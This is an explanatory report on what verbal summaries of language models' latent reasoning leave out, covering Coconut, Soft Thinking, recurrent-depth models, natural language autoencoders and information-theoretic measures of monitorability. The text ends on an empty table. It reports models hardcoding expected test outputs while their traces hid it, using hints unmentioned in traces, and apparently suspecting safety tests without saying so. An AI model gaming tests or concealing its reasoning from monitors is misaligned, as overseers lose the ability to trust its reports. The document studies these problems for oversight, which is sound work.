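# What verbal summaries of latent reasoning leave out, and how much detail is needed to catch bad reasoning

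## Latent trajectories, written traces and verbal summaries

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes with numbers and turns them into words only when it produces output. Most models that work through a problem before answering write out their steps in a text called a written trace or chain of thought. Since 2024, several research groups have also built models that use latent reasoning, in which some or all of the steps are vectors (long lists of numbers) with no text in between.

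Anyone who wants to check latent reasoning without reading raw numbers needs a verbal summary of it, which is far smaller than the process it describes and so has to leave something out. It may omit alternatives that the model held at the same time, how confident the model was, or a consideration that the model later abandoned. Loss alone is not a defect, since people want summaries because they are short. The questions are what a verbal summary loses and which of those losses prevent a reader from catching bad reasoning.

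### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector it learned for that token during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position in the text, using the current vector there and the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a text as becoming a path through the space of hidden states. The model converts the hidden state at the end of that path into a probability for every possible next token.

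The projection is a short formula. If h is the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the probabilities for the next token are

p = softmax(W·h)

where W is a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

To write a trace, the model computes p, draws one token from it, adds that token to the text and takes the token's embedding as its next input. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reasoning, and then generates the answer in the same way. A written trace loses information at each draw. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.5 and "multiply" 0.4, and draws "add", the trace contains the same word as it would if the probability of "add" had been 0.99. Later positions in the model can still use the vectors that its layers computed at earlier positions, but the reader sees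 only the word.

### Three ways to reason without writing

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. In latent mode, the model takes its last hidden state h as the next input, in place of the embedding of a sampled token. One special marker switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back to language. In most of the paper's experiments, the number of latent steps is fixed in advance.

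Their training method affects what a summary could recover. They start with a model that writes out its reasoning. In stages, they delete the first written step, then the first two, and so on, replacing each with one or two latent steps. The training score counts only the remaining text, so a latent step has to help predict that text but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. A latent step may therefore have no sentence-length translation.

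Coconut's results with GPT-2, a small and old model, were mixed. On grade-school math problems it reached 34.1 percent accuracy, compared with 42.9 percent for a model that wrote its steps and 16.5 percent for one that answered directly. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a web of made-up categories, Coconut scored 97.0 percent and the model that wrote its steps scored 77.5 percent. Hao and colleagues attribute the advantage to latent steps that encode several possible next moves at once, though Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found signs of this only in models trained from scratch.

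Soft Thinking needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, keep the whole distribution p and build the next input as an average of token embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

ẽ = Σₖ p[k] · e(k)

Here e(k) is the embedding of token k, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". Zhang and colleagues first filter out improbable tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities. The latent phase ends when the end-of-reasoning token becomes the most probable one, or when the distribution has stayed sharply peaked for a set number of steps. The model then samples its answer tokens as usual. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 2.48 percentage points across math and coding benchmarks, with up to 22.4 percent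 fewer tokens. However, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) presents evidence that the models rely mostly on the single most probable token, so it is doubtful that they make use of the mixture.

A Soft Thinking input comes from a list of tokens and their probabilities, which anyone with access to the model can print. A Coconut input can be any point in the space and has no such list. Researchers can still probe it by applying the projection W to see which tokens it favors, as Hao and colleagues did, but the training never required the probe's output to mean anything.

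Recurrent-depth models add computation in another direction. Coconut and Soft Thinking take extra steps along the sequence, one position after another. A recurrent-depth model applies the same layers over and over at each position before it produces a single token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the best-known example, Huginn-3.5B, from three blocks:

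e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
p = C(sᵣ)

The opening block P turns the input text x into vectors e. The core block R then runs r times, each time taking those vectors and the current state and returning a new state. The closing block C converts the last state into probabilities for the next token. The model has eight distinct layers, two in P, four in R and two in C, but with 32 repetitions it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. Each loop requires another full pass through the core block. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that memory use also grows in proportion to the number of loops with standard caching methods, and judges that a high loop count makes many such designs impractical on devices with little memory.

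Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, call the sequence of states in Huginn-3.5B the latent thinking trajectory and treat each of its 32 default steps as one thought. A state in this model has 5,280 numbers per position, so 32 steps produce 168,960 numbers for each output token. The token is one choice out of 65,536, which a computer can store in 16 bits. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because successive states overlap heavily and, as Du and colleagues observed, the last few barely change. Still, they regard the difficulty of inspecting these steps as a major weakness of the design, because readers can evaluate a written step but have no comparable way to tell what a latent one is about or whether it is correct.

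### Where a verbal account comes from

One way to get a verbal account of latent reasoning is to ask the model. It generates its report token by token, like any other output, from the preceding text and the vectors computed so far, and nothing copies the earlier hidden states into the reply. The report can miss information that the hidden states contain. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately when it saw a decoder's descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than when it saw the document. The tasks involved facts about a text, not steps in an argument, so the result applies to reports on reasoning only by analogy.

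The decoder in that experiment is a second source. It is a separate model trained to turn a hidden state into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair such a decoder with another model that tries to rebuild the hidden state from the words alone, and reward the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups this method with others, such as Activation Oracles, which answer free-form questions about a hidden state. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state, which takes too much compute to run on each token of a long transcript. In practice, a reader gets descriptions of selected moments.

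Most users of commercial systems see a summary of a written trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, explains that a different model from the one that reasons writes the summary, and that no setting returns the raw trace. On the newer Claude models, the summary is empty unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the summary is optional and the hidden trace may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

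OpenAI's page prints a sample summary for a question asking what the capital of France is. According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but chose to concentrate on a clear and direct answer. The answer is one plain sentence. The summary includes both a passing idea and the reason for setting it aside, but OpenAI does not show the trace behind it, so a reader cannot tell what the summary left out.

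A summary of a written trace can be no more complete than the trace. When a model reasons latently, it doesn't write those steps down, so a reader who wants them described in words must rely on the model's own report or on a decoder.

### Four tiers of access

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank four tiers of information that a monitor might see, starting with the computation itself and moving further from it. A monitor is a person or model that checks reasoning for errors or misconduct.

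- **Tier I, internal computation.** The monitor has the hidden states themselves, along with the causal pathways through them.
- **Tier II, raw reasoning trace.** The monitor has every token that the model generated before its answer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this possible; OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host such a model how to return the trace, a feature that OpenAI withholds from the models it hosts itself.
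- **Tier III, processed reasoning trace.** The monitor has a summarized, filtered or compressed version, such as the summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.
- **Tier IV, user-facing explanation.** The monitor has the explanation that appears in the finished reply or report.

Each step outward from the latent reasoning can remove information and add distortion. Li and colleagues expect a provider's summary to cut hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor would need to judge confidence. They also expect it to make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may even favor clarity or persuasion over accuracy. These expectations are plausible, but the paper's experiments cover only Tiers I and II, so they do not measure what a summary removes.

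Latent reasoning doesn't fit the ladder well. If a Coconut model takes its first three steps latently and writes the rest, its Tier II trace starts at the fourth step. If it takes every step latently, Tier II is empty, and the reader has only the raw vectors and whatever explanation comes with the answer. Decoder text is also hard to place, because producing it requires Tier I access but its reader gets a short passage of prose that may be no more reliable than a summary.

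A reasoning trace can be available to everyone and still omit or misstate what drove the answer. Li and colleagues distinguish visibility, which means only that some record of the reasoning is available, from faithfulness, which means that the record reflects the computation behind the answer. A third property, monitorability, means that a given monitor can use the record to detect a given fault more accurately than a simple baseline would.

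### Omission and falsehood

Suppose a model works out a drug dose. In its written trace, the model notes that the patient's weight is missing from the file, tries two estimates, settles on 70 kilograms and uses that to calculate the dose. A summary might read: "The model identified the drug, applied the standard dose per kilogram and checked the result against the permitted maximum." Every part of this summary is true, but it omits the guess about the weight, which is the only step a doctor would have objected to. If the summary had included the claim that the model took the weight from the file, anyone with the file could have shown that claim to be false.

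This second kind of falsehood is called confabulation when a report contains a plausible statement that does not match what it claims to describe. Decoders are prone to it, and Anthropic gives an example in which one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Readers can easily catch an error about the text by checking the text, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because there is nothing readable to compare them with. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the output and seek confirmation by other methods.

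The same researchers found what looks like omission in written reasoning. They put Claude models through safety tests, including one that gave a model the chance to destroy files while it was writing code. The models never wrote that they suspected a test, but the decoder's text pointed to such a suspicion 16 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations whose users had allowed their data to be used for training. If the decoder is right, a monitor could have read everything the models wrote, found no false statement and still missed something that may have shaped their behavior. However, the decoder's text sometimes contains fabrications. The lower rate in real conversations makes it less likely that the suspicion was purely fabricated, but it doesn't rule out that the decoder reacts to how artificial the test material looks.

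Readers can check a false sentence in a summary, but they usually discover an omission only by consulting a fuller record, and even that may not help. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the full trace, the answer and a reference answer for a set of security problems. When the jury graded one 14-billion-parameter model's analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, it matched the human grade 42 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53 percent of the time. A monitor that misses an error in a summary might therefore have missed it in the full trace too. To tell whether the summary caused the miss, one has to test the same monitor on the same cases with more and with less detail.

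## What it means for a summary to lose information

### Bits in a state and bits in a sentence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, one state can hold at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and a latent trajectory of six such states can hold at most 393,216 bits.

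Text can hold much less information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17, so a summary of 200 tokens carries at most about 3,400 bits. That is less than a hundredth of what the six states could hold. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison between a single state of 2,560 numbers and a single token. It gives 40,960 bits for the state and about 15 for the token, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one.

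These figures are limits on storage, and they overstate what a summary loses. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, write the two limits as

written trace: at most N · log₂|V| bits
latent trajectory: at most T · g · d · B bits

Here N is the number of tokens, |V| is the vocabulary size, T is the number of latent steps, g is the number of vectors per step, d is the number of dimensions in each vector, and B is the number of reliable bits per dimension. B can be far below 16, because small changes in a number may not affect what the model does next. Chen and colleagues add that a state may also hold noise and accidental correlations unrelated to the problem.

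Experiments on a related question suggest that a real vector holds far less information than the ceiling. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and searched for one input vector that would make it reproduce a chosen passage. The longest passages they could recover at 99 percent accuracy had 1,568 tokens. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of the ceiling. With strings of random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens, but the reduction in uncertainty barely changed, at about 4,500 bits.

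Even those bits are not all content the model can use. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required perfect reproduction and still fitted about 1,440 tokens, or 4,400 bits, into one vector. When they placed such a vector in front of ordinary test questions, accuracy dropped on multiple-choice questions even when the original passage was also in the input, and collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out its answers. The vector could make the model recite the passage, but it didn't work as a representation of what the passage meant. Tarasov and colleagues also found that equally good vectors for the same passage can lie far apart and point in nearly unrelated directions. The differences between these vectors take up room in the state but carry no information about the text.

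Both experiments used vectors that researchers had optimized for storage. A state that arises while a model reasons may hold much less information about the reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to take latent steps with only the final answer as a training signal, and it did no better on math problems than a version that answered directly, which got 18.7 percent right. Accuracy rose to 39.1 percent when they also trained the latent steps to predict the written steps that followed and to let a decoder recover the written steps that the latent ones had replaced. A probe trained to reconstruct the written steps from the states did badly on the first model and much better on the second, although the vectors had the same width in both. The probe could have missed information in a form it couldn't read, but the accuracy scores suggest that the first model's states held little worth summarizing.

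The ceiling of 3,400 bits for 200 tokens of text is also too high, because most sequences of tokens are not sentences that anyone would write. The passages in the experiment by Tarasov and colleagues carry about 3 bits per token for a model trained on English, so 200 tokens carry about 600 bits. A gap between state and summary remains, but a ratio of ceilings can't show whether the missing bits matter.

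### Entropy and mutual information

To ask what matters, one needs a measure of information about something in particular. Let Y be the answer to a question that a reader might ask about the reasoning. The entropy of Y is the reader's uncertainty before seeing any evidence:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers. A yes-or-no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because a reader who guesses the likely answer will usually be right.

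Now let Z be the latent trajectory. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for an ideal reader who has seen Z. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Suppose the reader starts at even odds and the trajectory always leaves them 90 percent sure of the answer. The trajectory then carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the question.

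The mutual information between a trajectory and the answer to a question can't exceed the entropy of the answer. Whether the model used a forbidden hint is a yes-or-no question, so even a trajectory with a ceiling of 393,216 bits carries at most one bit about it, and a single word in a summary could carry all of that information. The capacity figures are misleading mainly because readers seldom want the whole state. They want answers to a few questions, and those answers may be short.

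The data-processing inequality sets the limit on what a summary S can contribute. If the writer produces S from Z alone, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

Rewording, compressing or interpreting the trajectory can preserve or destroy information about Y, but can't add any. The condition about Z alone matters in practice because a summarizer is usually a language model with its own knowledge and may also have read the prompt. If the prompt contains an obvious hint, the summarizer can correctly say that the model used it by guessing from the prompt, even if nothing in the hidden states indicated this.

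The inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an intercepted message in code. In principle the coded text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since enough computation would recover one from the other. In practice an analyst can read only the plain text. Xu and colleagues define usable information by restricting the reader to a family V of methods for making predictions:

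I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Each term on the right is the lowest average uncertainty that any method in V can reach, the first without Z and the second with it. The formula gives ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible method. If V is limited, processing Z can increase the result, as decryption does for the analyst.

A human reader can understand little from a list of 4,096 numbers. A verbal summary of the list may lose most of the information, in Shannon's sense above, and still leave the reader knowing more than before. Similarly, a monitor may fail to notice evidence in a very long written trace. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that an ideal reader never does worse with the fuller record.

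### Sufficient summaries

A summary that reaches the limit has lost nothing about the question. It is a sufficient summary of Z for Y when

I(S;Y) = I(Z;Y)

A reader of a sufficient summary would assign the same probabilities to the possible answers as someone who had studied the whole trajectory. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses an equation of this form to define an ideal summary of the answers a model might give, and bases its SelfReflect score on that equation.

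The shortfall gives a measure of lossiness:

loss for Y = I(Z;Y) − I(S;Y) = I(Z;Y|S)

The last term is the information about Y that the trajectory would still give someone who already had the summary. The second equality holds if, as before, the summarizer worked from Z alone.

A summary can be sufficient without giving the reader any information about Y. If the trajectory contains nothing about Y, both sides of the definition are zero and a blank page is sufficient. For example, suppose a model states a false date because it learned the wrong one in training, and its states hold no sign of doubt. No summary of those states, however detailed, could reveal the error, so the reader would have to look up the date.

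Suppose a hidden state encodes only two facts: which of two answers the model will give (A) and whether it used a forbidden hint (U). The facts are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, so the state holds 2 bits. If a summarizer always reports A accurately and writes nothing else, as in "The model is going to choose the first answer," each summary carries 1 bit.

| Question | Information in the state | Information in the summary | Loss |
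|---|---|---|---|
| A: which answer? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| U: did it use the hint? | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The summary is complete for someone who only wants to know the answer, but it gives someone checking for cheating no information, so calling it "50 percent complete" would mislead both of them. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to a summary's usefulness. For example, the one-bit summary "Either the model chose the first answer and used the hint, or it chose the second and didn't" rules out half of the possible states, yet it leaves both A and U at even odds.

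Whether a summary loses important information depends on the question the reader wants to answer. A reader could learn from the summary of the drug-dose calculation which drug the model had identified, but a doctor couldn't use it to find out where the figure for the patient's weight came from, because it didn't mention that the weight was guessed.

### Writing before the question is known

When there are only two facts, the writer can mention both. But people can ask far more questions about real reasoning than a short summary can answer, and the writer usually finishes the summary before anyone asks one.

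In the smallest possible case of a summary losing information, a writer knows two yes-or-no facts but can leave only a one-bit note. A reader later receives the note and a question about one of the facts. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, by Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, compares quantum memory with ordinary memory. It proves that if the note is an ordinary bit, no scheme can guarantee the reader better than even odds of answering correctly, whichever fact the question concerns, even if the writer and the reader each make some choices at random.

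Their proof represents each note as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The point's coordinates are the reader's probabilities of saying yes to the first and second questions after reading that note. If the writer picks between the notes "0" and "1" at random, the result is a point on the straight line between their two points. For the reader to beat even odds on both questions whatever the facts are, each of the four possible combinations of facts needs a point inside the quarter of the square nearest the corner for its correct answers. A straight line can pass through the inside of at most three of the four quarters, so for at least one combination, the reader will be right about one of the questions no more than half the time.

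For example, the summary that names only the answer lets its reader do very well on A but only guess about U. Averaged over both questions, the reader is still right 75 percent of the time, so the average doesn't show that the reader is guessing about U.

With many facts, a writer can save space by accepting some errors. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, gives the length of the shortest description for a tolerated level of error:

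R(D) = min I(Z;S), over all ways of writing S for which the average error is at most D

Someone first has to choose what counts as an error and how much each error costs. For independent yes-or-no facts at even odds, with D as the share that the reader gets wrong, the answer is

R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per fact

where h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probabilities D and 1 − D. Recording 1,000 such facts without error takes 1,000 bits. Accepting errors in 1 percent of them brings the minimum down to 919 bits, accepting 10 percent brings it to 531, and accepting 20 percent brings it to 278. The first few errors save the most space. Ambainis and colleagues prove that the same formula is a lower limit when the reader will ask about only one fact and the writer doesn't know which, so waiting for a single question doesn't make the note much shorter.

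They also had to keep errors from always falling on the same facts, since an ordinary code that gets 90 percent of the facts right on average may get one particular fact wrong every time. They shuffle the facts at random before encoding them and record which shuffle they used, which spreads the errors evenly and adds very few bits. Prose summaries have the same problem. The person or model writing one keeps what seems important and drops the rest, without any such shuffling, so the errors and gaps fall in the same places each time.

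What a summary should keep depends on how errors are measured. If all 1,000 facts count equally, a summary that omits the use of a hint loses only a thousandth of its score. If omitting the hint counts as much as 500 other errors, the best summary of the same length will mention it and drop something else. A provider that writes summaries to help users follow an answer has in effect chosen a different weighting from the one an investigator looking for misconduct would choose. The writer has to guess which questions will matter, and is likely to guess badly about faults nobody has thought of yet.

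One way to avoid guessing what a reader will need is to store the hidden states and have a decoder describe them after the reader asks a question. Six states at 65,536 bits each take up about 49 kilobytes, so a short trajectory needs little storage, though a long one across many layers would need far more. The reader then doesn't depend on what a summarizer chose to include, but still has to think of the right question, and the decoder has to be able to answer it from the states.

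### Applying tests for written traces to summaries

Researchers have used the same mathematics to judge written traces. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, consider a prompt P, a written trace C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, they argue, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so by way of the trace, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut from P straight to A. They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

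- **Sufficiency:** H(A|C) is low. Someone who reads the trace can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) ≈ 0. Once someone has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. Changing the trace changes the answer.

Their "sufficiency" concerns how much uncertainty about the answer remains, whereas a sufficient summary matches the full process on a chosen question, even if both leave the reader uncertain.

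An experiment on code repair shows why the conditions are needed. Jia and colleagues rewarded models for passing visible tests, and the models learned to hardcode the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces contained generic remarks about debugging and almost never mentioned the hardcoding. A reader couldn't have predicted the program from such a trace, and the test cases in the prompt, which determined the program, had bypassed the trace.

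Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and measuring how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two conditions, they prefer to measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the prompt and in the trace. They checked these estimates on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent, and all three estimates ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. A different estimate of necessity, based on removing the trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. The check covered only two models, and Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of what happens inside a model.

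Sufficiency and completeness become trivial to satisfy when C is replaced with S, a summary written after the fact. If S states the answer, H(A|S) is zero, so S is sufficient. S is also complete, because the prompt can't add information about an answer that the reader already knows for certain. In the two-fact example, the sentence that names only the answer passes both tests but contains nothing about the hint. A written trace that ends by stating its answer can pass both tests in the same way, which is one reason the third condition is important.

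A summary written afterwards can't meet that third condition. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out that the tokens of a written trace help produce the answer because the model reads them back. Anyone can test this by editing the tokens and checking whether the answer changes. Editing a provider's summary or a decoder's description can't change the answer, because the model computed the answer without it. Evidence that a model depends on its written trace is therefore not evidence that a summary of that trace is accurate.

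Predicting the answer is also the wrong target for a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, split the information that a trace carries about a model's output into two parts. With Y as the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program games its tests:

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P)

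The first part on the right concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the first part is zero, a trace can still be highly informative about the output, but it gives even a perfect monitor no advantage over reading the prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the output and the prompt. Hint use often doesn't fit that assumption, because a model can reach the same answer with or without the hint, and then only a record of the process can distinguish the two cases.

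A summary S of latent reasoning is complete with respect to a property Y if I(Z;Y|S) ≈ 0, meaning that the latent trajectory Z adds almost no information about Y once S is known. This is the completeness condition for a trace, with the trajectory in place of the prompt and the property in place of the answer. It is harder to test for a summary than for a trace, because the evaluator has to choose Y in advance and know its true value in each case, for instance by planting a hint and confirming that it changed the answer. The evaluator also needs the hidden states, or at least a good estimate of what an ideal reader could learn from them.

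When a provider summarizes a written trace, and the trace itself records only part of the computation, the losses add up:

I(Z;Y) − I(S;Y) = [I(Z;Y) − I(C;Y)] + [I(C;Y) − I(S;Y)]

Z is the model's whole internal computation. The first bracket is the information the model left out of the trace, and the second is what the summarizer cut. If the model used the hint and left no sign of it in the trace, the first bracket is the full bit and the second is zero, so an evaluator who compared the summary only with the trace would find no loss.

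## Measured loss when hidden states are turned into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, measure what a verbal summary loses by rebuilding the hidden state from the summary and comparing the result with the original. The resulting number measures how well a machine can rebuild the state, so it doesn't show how well a person reading the summary would understand it.

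### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy becomes the decoder. They prompt it to describe a vector, and replace the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt with h, a hidden state from the studied model. They typically take h from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The decoder receives neither the text that the model was processing nor the text it generated next. It produces a description of four or five short passages, with fewer than 500 tokens in total. The other copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, becomes the reconstructor. It takes the description as input and produces ĥ, an estimate of h.

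An untrained decoder writes nonsense because it has never received a hidden state in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text that broke off at random points and asked it to summarize what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there. They then trained the decoder to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the end of each text, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden state from the summary. They acknowledge that training the decoder on another model's guesses introduces biases, which they did not study carefully.

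The main training needs no summaries. The decoder writes several descriptions of the same state, and the training makes it more likely to write the kind that brings ĥ closest to h. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average state scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter of the error from always guessing the average. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

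### What the score counts

The score's formula measures distance and weights every direction in the space equally, whether or not the model uses it, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description lost 30 percent of the meaning. Tarasov and colleagues stored passages in vectors and found that two vectors can lie far apart and still encode the same text. If the unexplained part of a state consists of differences like these, the description has lost nothing a reader would want.

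A small unexplained part of a hidden state may still contain the one fact that matters. Two math problems that differ in a single number can produce very similar hidden states. If the distance between those states is small compared with the reconstruction error, a decoder can leave out the number with almost no loss in score. Researchers who tested the decoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B found that its reconstructions distinguished one problem from another but barely responded when only a number changed.

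Some losses don't affect the score at all, however good the reconstructor is, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it provides one of the two bits needed to identify the state. For states and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

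2 − 2 · ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the states that fit the description. Left and right cancel out, so μ is zero, just as it was for all four directions. The error stays at 2 and the decoder earns nothing for a true and informative word.

### Shorter and tidier descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote finished descriptions and measured how much the score fell, to test whether the decoder and reconstructor had developed a code hidden from readers. The score fell only a little when they paraphrased the text, shuffled its passages or translated it into French. It fell a lot when they compressed the text to two or three sentences, or rewrote it for coherence and removed contradictory claims.

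The reconstructor was trained on long English descriptions but still handled French, so the large drop after compression is more likely to come from missing content than from an unfamiliar format. This is fairly direct evidence that a longer summary would have contained more information about the state than a short one.

It is more surprising that removing contradictions makes reconstruction worse, since a good editor would remove them. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests a reason. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the decoder offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the last two surnames resemble the true one. A reconstructor may get closer to the hidden state by combining several close guesses than by relying on any one. Contradictory guesses could also show a human reader that the decoder was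 unsure of the name, which a version with only one name would hide.

### True themes and false details

To find out which claims readers can trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the decoder's claims against those texts. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the decoder named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

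A more detailed report can therefore contain both more true claims and more false ones. Suppose 90 percent of claims about themes are true, but only 30 percent of claims about details are. A report with two themes then contains 0.2 false claims on average. Including ten details adds an average of three true claims and seven false ones, and the reader can't tell from the report which are true.

Lek and colleagues tested four decoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76 to 93 percent of their claims were either unsupported by the source text or contradicted by it. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions answered questions about the texts' topic, tense and other properties correctly 79 to 86 percent of the time. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. A description can therefore be informative even when most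 of its claims are unsupported or contradicted. The check may also be too harsh, because it compares claims with the text alone. If a decoder correctly reports something that the model inferred, a judge may mark the claim as unsupported.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They then tried a different reward, which gives credit for ruling out possibilities even when the average state doesn't change. On Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 61 percent with this reward and 78 percent with the usual one, while accuracy on the questions about the text was almost the same. Some of the false claims therefore seem to come from what the training rewards, not from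 the amount of detail, though 61 percent is still a poor rate for anyone who reads the claims literally.

The researchers' habit of looking for recurring themes has some support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions from the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. They also found that deleting a single true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

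A reconstruction can depend on false details. In an informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a researcher trained a decoder and found that about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in its text were unsupported. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while keeping them but changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on a claim's wording even though the claim is false. Paraphrases and translations normally keep names, so the rewriting tests could have missed information encoded in the choice of names.

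Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the state. A library's shelf number likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. They are right about what the reconstruction score shows, but the descriptions can still be useful, since Lek and colleagues' separate model learned a good deal from them.

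### Text compared with direct readouts

Chalnev independently built a pair of models, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, that show the difference between identifying a state and describing it. Chalnev took states from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, described each one in text, rebuilt it from the description, and looked for the closest match among 1,000 originals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the closest match was the right one 95.7 percent of the time, but that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

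Chalnev then compared the descriptions with linear probes. A linear probe answers one fixed question using a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights learned from labeled examples. To test the descriptions, Chalnev had GPT-5 read each one and answer the same question. Every question had two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time if both were equally common.

| Question about the source text | Probe on the hidden state | GPT-5 reading the description |
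|---|---|---|
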